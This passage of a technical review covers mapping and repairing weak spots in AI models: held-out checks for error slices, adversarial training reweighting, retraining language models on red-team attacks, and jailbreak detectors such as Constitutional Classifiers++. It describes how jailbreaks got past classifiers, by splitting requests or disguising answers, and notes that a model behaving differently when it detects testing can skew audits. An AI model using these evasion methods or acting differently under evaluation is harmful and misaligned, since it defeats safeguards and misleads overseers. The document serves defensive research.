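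Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task with a known source of difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables, and some questions required three lookups instead of one. It got 58 of 160 questions wrong, with an error rate of 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five were versions of the same problem with three-lookup questions. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables. The error rate on three-lookup questions was 67 percentage points higher than on the rest in the discovery set and 48 points higher in the held-out set.

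JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, although it tested 41 properties on the latter. SliceLine, a slice-search program, found a group of LongBench v2 questions with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. In another analysis of the same benchmark, the one property that stood out from the decoys had a gap of 36 points on the discovery set but only 5 on the held-out set. Without the held-out set, a developer might have tried to repair a weakness that was mostly due to chance.

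Finding no pattern in the errors is weak evidence that none exists, because the samples contained only 115 to 160 questions. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It had an 80% chance of confirming a true gap only when the gap reached about 36 to 37 points in two of the settings and 46 to 47 points in the one modelled on LongBench v2.

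JANUS also reported more false patterns than Benjamini–Hochberg. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that any pattern found had to be false, and applied the same held-out check to both methods. JANUS reported at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of trials, depending on the dataset, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the highest rate to about 4%. On the real data, Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.10 selected the same six patterns as JANUS and, like JANUS, found none in the benchmarks. An auditor may as well use the older Benjamini–Hochberg method and keep the held-out check.

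Repantis and colleagues give a formula for the number of held-out examples needed. If p₁ and p₀ are the error rates inside and outside the slice, δ the gap between them, π the share of examples in the slice and c the smallest gap worth reporting, then

n ≈ z² · [ p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π) ] / (δ − c)²

where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. Suppose attacks succeed on 35% of inputs in a slice and 20% elsewhere, and c is 10 points. The auditor needs about 220 held-out inputs if half of them are in the slice, but about 1,340 if only 5% are. The discovery step comes on top of that.

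These calculations also assume independent examples, so an auditor should draw fresh prompts for the held-out set rather than reuse prompts from a MAP-Elites archive.

### Does the map still hold after an update?

Mitra replayed the attacks stored for each Gemma generation on the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of them produced harmful answers, compared with 12% to 34% on the generation they were developed against. Plain harmful requests succeeded 11.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4, more often than the replayed attacks did, so old attacks were almost useless for finding the new models' weaknesses.

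The weakest category also changed. Cybercrime had the highest success rate in the first three generations, at 47% to 83%, but its rate fell to 2% in Gemma 4, where misinformation was highest at 53%. The judge was unreliable, since a larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the judge had labelled harmful. Errors of that size could explain small shifts between categories, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 83% to 2%.

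Even a minor update can change where a model is weakest. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was weakest on operational and technical requests, Fable 5 on requests for information, and Fable 5.1 on requests where persuasion helps. Fable 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. The study advises operators not to rely on an assessment of the previous version.

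*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer models of the same family. This is compatible with the other results, since a model can become safer overall while its remaining weaknesses shift to different inputs.

A developer has to repeat the same test to tell whether a weakness has gone. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the benchmark's previous release. The paper warns against reading this as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed. Rerunning the old prompts after updating a model shows whether known failures remain, but the developer needs a new search to find any that the update introduced.

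A change in users can make a map out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose a slice contains two kinds of request, on which attacks succeed 5% and 40% of the time. If the second kind grows from 10% to 50% of the slice, the slice's success rate rises from 8.5% to 22.5%. The developer can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if the audit recorded results for the two kinds separately.

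A language model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose it detects a share s of the test prompts in a cell and refuses all of them. The map shows only (1 − s) times the true success rate. If two cells both have a true rate of 20%, and the model detects 90% of the elaborate role-play prompts in one but 20% of the plainer prompts in the other, the map will show 2% and 16%, so the error changes the ranking of the cells as well as the overall level.

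Something similar may happen with well-known attacks. In the MLCommons benchmark, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to attack prompts than to the same requests stated plainly, possibly because these models have learned to refuse anything written in a familiar attack style. An auditor can look for this by rewriting a sample of prompts from each cell to resemble ordinary users' messages and checking whether the success rate rises more in some cells than in others.

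## Whether training on the weak subsets repairs them

Adversarial training raises an image classifier's average robustness but leaves some classes much weaker than others. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, trained a network on attacked versions of all the CIFAR-10 training images. Without this training, its robust accuracy was close to zero. With it, the average was about 69% under AutoAttack, but the classes differed widely:

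| Car | Ship | Truck | Horse | Plane | Frog | Deer | Bird | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 81% | 81% | 79% | 77% | 77% | 60% | 53% | 53% | 41% |

Losch and colleagues cite earlier reports of such gaps by Benz and colleagues (2020) and Tian and colleagues (2021). In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) credit Xu and colleagues with showing that both clean and robust accuracy vary more between classes in adversarially trained models than in ordinary ones. According to *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, adversarial training unfairly hurts the classes that are already harder to classify.

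A repair based on a vulnerability map has worked if the weak group now resists a strong new attack, the other groups have not become weaker, and accuracy on clean inputs has not dropped.

### How a map enters the training loss

Ordinary adversarial training gives every attacked input the same weight. A developer with a map can vary the weights:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Here δᵢ is the change the attack makes to input i, and ℓ is the loss on that input. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the weight depends on the margin between the model's confidence in the correct class and in its strongest rival. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, give the formula as

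wᵢ ∝ sigmoid(−γ · (marginᵢ − β))

where γ and β are settings. With γ = 5 and β = 0, three attacked images with margins of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 get weights of about 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02, so the safest image almost drops out of the training.

A developer can also weight whole classes. If Lₖ is the average loss on attacked images of class k, the most direct aim is to make the worst class as good as possible:

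min over θ of [ max over k of Lₖ(θ) ]

Training only on whichever class is currently worst can make the model swing back and forth between classes. A smoother method, a form of distributionally robust optimization, keeps a weight qₖ for each class and raises it faster when the loss is high:

new qₖ = qₖ · exp(η · Lₖ) / Σⱼ qⱼ · exp(η · Lⱼ)

Suppose the losses are 0.4 for cars, 1.0 for dogs and 1.6 for cats, the weights start out equal, and η is 0.5. The new weights are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. The training program then updates the model with these weights. Suppose that raising one of the model's parameters has no effect on cars, increases the dog loss at a rate of 0.60 and reduces the cat loss at a rate of 0.55. With equal weights, the total loss rises at a rate of (0.60 − 0.55)/3, or about 0.02, so training lowers the parameter. With the new weights, the rate is 0.32 · 0.60 − 0.44 · 0.55, or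 about −0.05, so training raises the parameter, which reduces the cat loss but increases the dog loss.

### What the stronger group can lose

Tran and colleagues show how large this loss can be with a classifier that has one feature and one threshold. Take two equally common classes with normally distributed values. Class A has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The classifier answers "B" above the threshold. Their formulas put the most accurate threshold at 0.79 and the one that gives both classes the same error rate at −0.67. The table adds an attacker who can move each value by 0.5:

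| | Most accurate threshold | Equal-error threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, errors without attack | 3.6% | 36.9% |
| Class B, errors without attack | 48.4% | 36.9% |
| Class A, errors under attack | 9.8% | 56.6% |
| Class B, errors under attack | 52.3% | 40.8% |

The weaker class becomes more robust, but the average error rate under attack rises from 31% to 49%. Setting the threshold at −0.33 instead would equalize the two classes' error rates under attack at 43.4%, which is still a bad trade for class A.

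A single threshold can't help one class without hurting the other. A large network has more freedom, so helping one class need not hurt the other as much. However, in experiments with several image tasks and architectures, Tran and colleagues also found that equalizing accuracy across groups made deep networks more vulnerable.

### A gain that disappeared under a stronger attack

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which weights training images by how many steps of projected gradient descent it takes to make the model misclassify them. Images that take few steps get large weights, so that the many images that are hard to attack don't dominate training.

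GAIRAT seemed to work well until Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, changed one line of the attack. They multiplied the model's logits by 10 before calculating the loss. This leaves the predicted class the same but changes the gradient that the attack follows. On CIFAR-10, they report:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | Same attack, scaled logits |
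|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.6% | 46.7% | 52.6% |
| GAIRAT | 85.5% | 53.8% | 43.9% |

A fair comparison uses the most damaging attack on each model. With a longer attack that restarts from several points, the lowest scores were 46.1% for ordinary adversarial training and 43.3% for GAIRAT, so GAIRAT went from leading by seven percentage points to trailing by about three.

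Hitaj and colleagues conclude that GAIRAT had partly hidden the useful gradients instead of removing the weakness. When a model's logits are close together, the gradient pushes the image towards several wrong classes at once. Scaling the logits makes the nearest wrong class dominate the gradient, so the attack pushes the image mainly towards that class.

Kanai and colleagues found the same pattern in other methods that concentrate on weak images. On CIFAR-10, almost all of them were more robust than ordinary adversarial training to projected gradient descent but less robust to the strongest attacks in AutoAttack. The logit margins suggest that the weighting made the model less robust on easy images without making it more robust on hard ones. Ordinary adversarial training produced one group of images with large margins and another with small margins, while weighted training left nearly all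 the images with small margins.

A simplified model in the same paper helps explain why larger weights have so little effect. If training can move an image's logits freely, the margin after a long training time t is roughly log(K·w·t), where K is the number of classes and w is the image's weight. Doubling the weight therefore adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to the margin.

Kanai and colleagues propose a different loss for images with small margins. It treats each class as a separate yes/no question:

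ℓ = −z_y + Σₖ log(1 + exp(zₖ))

where zₖ is the logit for class k and z_y the logit for the correct class. In the simplified model, the margin eventually becomes twice as large as with the usual loss, whatever the weights. In their experiments, this method beat ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. Concentrating on weak images can therefore help, but a developer who only increases their weights may get a model that looks more robust and isn't.

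### Train on the hard examples or the easy ones?

Li and Spratling (2025) found that many of the least vulnerable training images were still classified correctly when changed by about 30 times the perturbation budget. It seems wasteful to keep attacking such images. In *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, Feng, Fan and Sun (2025) therefore use the margin to estimate each image's vulnerability and filter the data so that adversarial training concentrates on images near the decision boundary. They report better clean and robust accuracy than the leading fast adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with up to 76% greater efficiency.

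*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) recommends the opposite. Its method, EasyCore, trains an ordinary model and records the gradient of the loss with respect to each image after every pass through the data. It then keeps only the images whose gradients are smallest on average. For the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, with the usual logistic loss, the gradient's size is about 0.6 at (1, 1) and 0.002 at (3, 1). EasyCore would keep the second point, which is farther from the boundary, while a filter for vulnerable data would choose the first.

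Ramesh and colleagues compared EasyCore with random subsets of the same size. The table gives robust accuracy after adversarial training with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255:

| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10, EasyCore | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, EasyCore | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 19.9% | 14.1% |
| 40% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 23.5% | 19.2% |
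| 60% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 25.5% | 22.4% |

EasyCore did best in every comparison in this table, but on 100 ImageNet classes the random subset did slightly better when both kept 40% of the images (52.8% against 51.7%). Ramesh and colleagues also tested ordinary training without attacks. Keeping the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 49.5% to 56.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 89.6%. The attack in that test had a tenth of the usual budget, so it changed each pixel by less than one brightness level.

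The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different questions. Ramesh and colleagues ask which images to keep if the developer has to throw the rest away. In that case, a model may learn more from a small set of typical images than from a small set of odd or mislabelled ones. They compare their small sets with other small sets, not with all the data, and robust accuracy was still rising as they kept more images. Feng and colleagues ask where to concentrate adversarial training, and compare their method with other fast ones.

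EasyCore also doesn't repair weak subsets. After ordinary training, its advantage over a random subset was on the easy images, which were already more robust. On ImageNet, Ramesh and colleagues had to balance the number of images per class because some classes are easier to learn than others. Without this step, a developer who kept only easy images could discard much of the class that most needs repair.

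Other studies support attacking only part of the data. In *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, Gupta and Narayan (2023) identified training images whose predicted class changed when they added random noise or a few grid lines. They attacked only these images, about 30–40% of the total, and mixed this with ordinary training on the full set. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 86.1% when they attacked every image, and training took 25 hours instead of 50. They used a one-step attack for training and report no test with a stronger one. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025), attacking only selected images matched or exceeded full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit set MNIST, and cut attack computation by up to half. These results show that a map of weak inputs can reduce the computation adversarial training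 needs, but not that it makes the weak groups as robust as the others.

### Training on attacked cats also protects trucks

Losch and colleagues tested more directly what happens when a developer attacks only one group. In Subset Adversarial Training, the model trains on all the images, but only those in a chosen subset are attacked. They first attacked one CIFAR-10 class at a time and measured robust accuracy on the other nine, which averaged 37.8% when they attacked only cats and 17.1% when they attacked only cars. Attacking classes that were harder to classify generally protected the others more.

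This protection doesn't depend on how similar the classes look. Training on attacked cats gave trucks a robust accuracy of 53%, compared with 35% from training on attacked cars. Cats got little protection in return. Their robust accuracy reached only 3% to 12% when the program attacked any other single class, so a developer can't expect the weakest class to benefit from training on attacks against other classes.

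The attacked class itself did better than when the program attacked every class:

| Class | Only this class attacked | All classes attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 41% |
| Dog | 61% | 53% |
| Bird | 80% | 53% |
| Car | 94% | 85% |

Average robust accuracy over all ten classes was about 39% in the cats-only model, compared with 69% after full adversarial training. A developer who looked only at cats would miss this and call the first result a successful repair. Training may have protected cats partly by moving the decision boundary towards neighbouring classes such as dogs, which had a robust accuracy of just 25% in that model.

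With larger subsets, choosing the hardest classes gave better results on CIFAR-10 than choosing classes at random, until the subset included eight of the ten classes. On CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, random choice did about as well overall. Losch and colleagues also selected individual images from the whole dataset, ranking them by how uncertain an ordinary classifier was about them. Attacking the hardest images worked much better than attacking the easiest, but only about as well as attacking the same number chosen at random. Attacking half the images brought robust accuracy close to that of full adversarial training.

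A developer doesn't need a map to choose training images if a random half works as well as the most vulnerable half. The benefit then comes from attacking enough varied images. Losch and colleagues suggest that diversity matters more than closeness to the decision boundary. But they measured uncertainty in an ordinary network, and a map based on attacks against the model under repair might lead to a better choice of images. Any test of such a map should include a random subset of the same size for comparison.

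### Repairing a language model and attacking it again

Developers usually repair a language model by fine-tuning it on successful attack prompts paired with safe answers. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their Rainbow Teaming search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave 1,500 prompts, and then fine-tuned the model to refuse those from 12 of the runs. On the 300 prompts from the other three runs, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4, and scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

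They then ran the search again on the repaired model, and 39% of the prompts it stored worked. The same search had reached 92% before the repair, so the training did help. But the 0.3% figure greatly understated the remaining weakness, because the prompts used to measure it were written to exploit weaknesses that the training had just removed.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, automated the cycle of attack and repair. In each round, three red-teaming methods attack the current model. A program tries several ways of training on the successful attacks, and accepts the version with the largest safety gain that still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as the original model. The next round attacks the accepted version. The table gives the results for four models. WildJailbreak supplied the original requests for training, with separate ones for the test,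 while X-Teaming is an attack over several turns that the training didn't use:

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak success, before and after | X-Teaming success, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.1%, 0.5% | 80.5%, 17.0% | 96.0%, 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.2%, 2.6% | 100%, 27.7% | 96.0%, 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.2%, 0.7% | 98.7%, 37.7% | 96.4%, 98.4% |
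| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1%, 0.4% | 64.8%, 43.4% | 88.4%, 85.6% |

The X-Teaming results are good evidence that the repair also protects against attacks not used in training. X-Teaming succeeded 56.7% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of the leading models in the comparison, and less often against all four repaired models. The repaired models kept most of their other abilities, though Ministral's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%.

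For each model, the cycle ended when no new version passed the acceptance test, which could happen while other attacks still worked. To pass, a version had to lower the attack success rate on held-out requests from the original WildJailbreak pool, where there may have been little left to gain. Safin-1's cycle stopped after one round with a success rate of 0.4% on WildJailbreak, although X-Teaming still succeeded 43.4% of the time. A developer could avoid stopping too early by including a harder attack in the acceptance test and using another for the final evaluation.

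Zheng and colleagues mainly report overall rates, so their results don't show whether particular types of request stayed weak. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* does divide its data into groups. It concerns language models that lose their safety training when someone later fine-tunes them on harmful data. The method separates safety examples the model forgets easily from those it retains. It then trains more on whichever group is doing worse, as in the example with cars, dogs and cats. Across four fine-tuning tasks, this reduced harmful answers while preserving performance on the tasks. But groups based on what a model forgets may differ from the groups of prompts that break it.

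### A repair that may have switched off the toxicity detector

The components that Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off in their toxicity classifiers were attention heads, small parts of a language model. The researchers chose the two heads in each classifier that did most to make attacks succeed, and compared this repair with two kinds of retraining. One was adversarial training with a one-step attack, and the other added attacked comments to the training data. They used two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and two datasets, Jigsaw (comments written by people) and ToxiGen (statements written by a language model). Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy on attacked comments:

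| Classifier and data | No repair | Two heads off | One-step adversarial training | Attacked comments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 0% | 94.7%, 66.0% | 95.0%, 42.7% | 88.7%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 0% | 93.9%, 73.1% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 0.2% | 81.4%, 29.1% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 82.9%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 0% | 85.5%, 29.8% | 86.9%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

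On Jigsaw, switching off two heads seems to be the best repair, and it requires no retraining. On ToxiGen, adding attacked comments works better. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to how the classifiers work. The Jigsaw classifiers depend heavily on a single head, while the ToxiGen classifiers spread the task over many.

The Jigsaw result is less impressive when toxic and non-toxic comments are counted separately. Only 7.9% of the comments in the clean test are toxic, so a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would be 92.1% accurate. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied this share, switching off the heads in RoBERTa lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. These two figures imply that the repaired classifier lost about 41 points of accuracy on toxic comments and gained about 3 on non-toxic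 ones.

The same imbalance inflates the accuracy on attacked comments. The attack fooled RoBERTa on 2,415 of 7,400 Jigsaw comments, and at most 583 of those 2,415 can have been toxic. If the comparison used these comments, a program that always answered "non-toxic" would get at least 76% of them right, more than the repaired classifier's 73.1%. For BERT, the figures are 88% and 66.0%. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from answering "non-toxic" more often, which also means missing more toxic comments.

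The effect of switching off the heads also varied by demographic group. On Jigsaw, BERT regained 49.7 points of accuracy on attacked comments that mention Black people and 57.5 points on those that mention white people. Accuracy rose by 90 points or more for some smaller groups, but each of these had fewer than 30 comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not break down the two kinds of retraining by group, so it is unclear from their results which repair treats the groups most equally.

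Like the repairs tested with CONSERVAttack, switching off the heads was evaluated only on attacks built against the original model. An attacker who knew which heads were off could look for attacks that work through the others. For the retraining, the table shows each model at its best point during one-step adversarial training. But after one more pass through the data, accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments fell from 42.7% to 10.9% for BERT and from 69.0% to 12.4% for RoBERTa.

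## Whether a map can be turned into a working detector

A developer can put a filter in front of a model instead of retraining it. A vulnerability map can help with two kinds of filter. A detector tries to recognise inputs that somebody has altered or worded to make the model fail. A routing rule sends every input in a known weak subset to a person or a stronger model, whether or not the input is an attack. The bank in the earlier example could train a detector to look for a forger's faint marks, or it could have a clerk read every printed cheque from a new customer. A forger can't get past this rule by making the marks subtler, but can avoid the clerk by using an older account. The rule also makes honest new customers wait.

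A routing rule only needs to identify which inputs belong to the subset. In a margin-consistent classifier, for example, a small logit margin is enough. Detecting an attacked input is harder. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) describes it as no easier than classifying the input correctly, but still useful where a system can reject the input or alert a person.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

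Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless inputs. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of the inputs it flags are attacks. In general,

share of alarms that are attacks = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Catching every attack would barely change the result. For half the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless inputs. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and harmless inputs, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, which is why such tests can be so misleading.

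The false-alarm rate can also be much higher in use than in testing. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using four small models and twelve families of published attacks. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, a detector called MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With a target of 1% false alarms, no detector's average detection rate exceeded 41.6% on any model.

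A common summary measure, how often an attack prompt scores above a harmless one, does not show this problem. On Llama-3, MTK scored prompts from one attack family above harmless prompts about 92% of the time, yet it caught only 0.2% of those attack prompts at the 5% threshold. Both results are possible because if every attack prompt scores just above 92% of harmless prompts, no attack prompt reaches the top 5%.

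### Why known attacks are not enough

A detector trained on the attacks in a map learns whatever distinguishes them from ordinary inputs. This may be a pattern that comes from the program that wrote them and won't appear in another attacker's prompts. The CONSERVAttack detector has the same limitation. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the safety classifier LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. When three attack methods disguised the same requests, it blocked only 50, 20 and 12.

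A developer can use a map to add the attacks a detector missed to its training data. Tehabsim and colleagues tried something similar with MTK, which classifies a prompt by its position among 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with examples resembling a family of attacks that MTK missed. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who updates a detector from a map should therefore retest it on every kind of attack.

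Some detectors learn only from clean inputs, so they don't need attack examples. Bhusal and colleagues propose one that adds noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's output and the importance of each pixel change. It still relies on an assumption about how attacked images respond to noise. They say noise affects attacked images more than clean ones when the images are simple, such as handwritten digits, but less when the images are complex.

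These detectors also need to be tested against adaptive attacks, which try to fool the model and the detector together. Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detection methods they studied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

Detectors for language models have often failed against attacks adapted to get past them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Some that stopped nearly all fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve published defences.

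Adaptive tests can also show that a new design is better. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) used an adaptive attack to raise the success rate against one detector from a reported 0% to as much as 53.4%. The paper's replacement detector compares 15 internal measurements of each prompt with their normal pattern. An attacker with full knowledge of this detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation, because changes that made the model comply also tended to make the measurements look abnormal.

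### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses detectors called Constitutional Classifiers, mainly to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has repeatedly redesigned them after attacks. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

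*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad weaknesses that later red teaming found in the earlier system, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Some attacks split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless and had the model put them back together. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. Its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

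Grouping the attacks this way suggested that they shared a cause, which was that the answer classifier had no access to the prompt. More training examples could not have fixed this. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange and checks the answer against the prompt while the model is still writing. The new classifier more than halved the rate at which red teamers found serious weaknesses, but cost 50% more to run.

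They reduced the cost with a two-stage cascade. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate and expensive classifier. Because the first stage only passes exchanges on, its false alarms don't result in refusals. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

cost of first stage + share of traffic passed on × 1

In the first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was about 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on all traffic. The final system's first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so its total is about 0.055, an eighth as much. The drawback is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second stage.

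The first stage is a linear probe, which takes very little compute. As Claude processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score z for how harmful the exchange looks so far. In training, the program averages z over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm.

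Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, even if only the end is harmful. The program therefore weights the error at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's score for that token. If the opening of an exchange scores −3 and a later passage scores 2, the opening gets a weight of 0.05 and the later passage 7.4. The probe is penalized very little for a low score on a harmless opening, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

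When the probe sends an exchange to the second classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This combination worked better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier shared fewer mistakes. Anthropic also argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. JBShield also relies on internal signals, and the attack on it shows that this is not enough when the attacker has the model's weights, though Claude's weights are not public.

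Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | High-risk weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Queries refused in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
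| Whole-exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours, but no attack that worked on all eight questions.

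The final system clearly costs less to run than the separate classifiers, but it is less certain that it is more secure. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If the two were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the final system would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed four of the eight questions between the tests.

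The refusal rate comes from a month in which the system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries in the background. At 0.05%, the system flags 500 queries in a million. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught 95% of them, 19% of the flagged queries would be attacks, compared with about 1% for the detector in the earlier example.

### What still gets through

Expert testers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a field) for the two-stage cascade without the probe. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attack that beat Constitutional Classifiers, but it does not name the ++ version among its targets. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary by UK AISI, the government institute that carried out the work,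 recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because even better classifiers may not stop such attacks if they judge one exchange at a time.

Hours of human red teaming are also becoming weaker evidence of security. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the best human entries to its bounties on three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

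A detector also protects only the topics and traffic it covers. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs around a classifier can work as jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in coverage.

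### Can a filter remove a weak region?

Munshi and colleagues argue that one kind of filter can never remove the weak regions on their maps. They put three filters in front of Llama-3-8B and ran their grid search again. One screened prompts for improbable sequences of words, one paraphrased every prompt, and one rewrote prompts according to a set of safety principles. Of the 370 cells that were vulnerable without a filter, 76.5%, 70.0% and 27.3% respectively were still vulnerable. The numbers of cells follow from the percentages in the paper:

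| Filter | Filled cells | Vulnerable cells | Of the original 370, still vulnerable | No longer vulnerable | Of those, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 370 | – | – | – |
| Improbable wording | 329 | 310 | 283 | 87 | at least 68 |
| Paraphrase | 318 | 283 | 259 | 111 | at least 76 |
| Safety rewriter | 117 | 107 | 101 | 269 | at least 259 |

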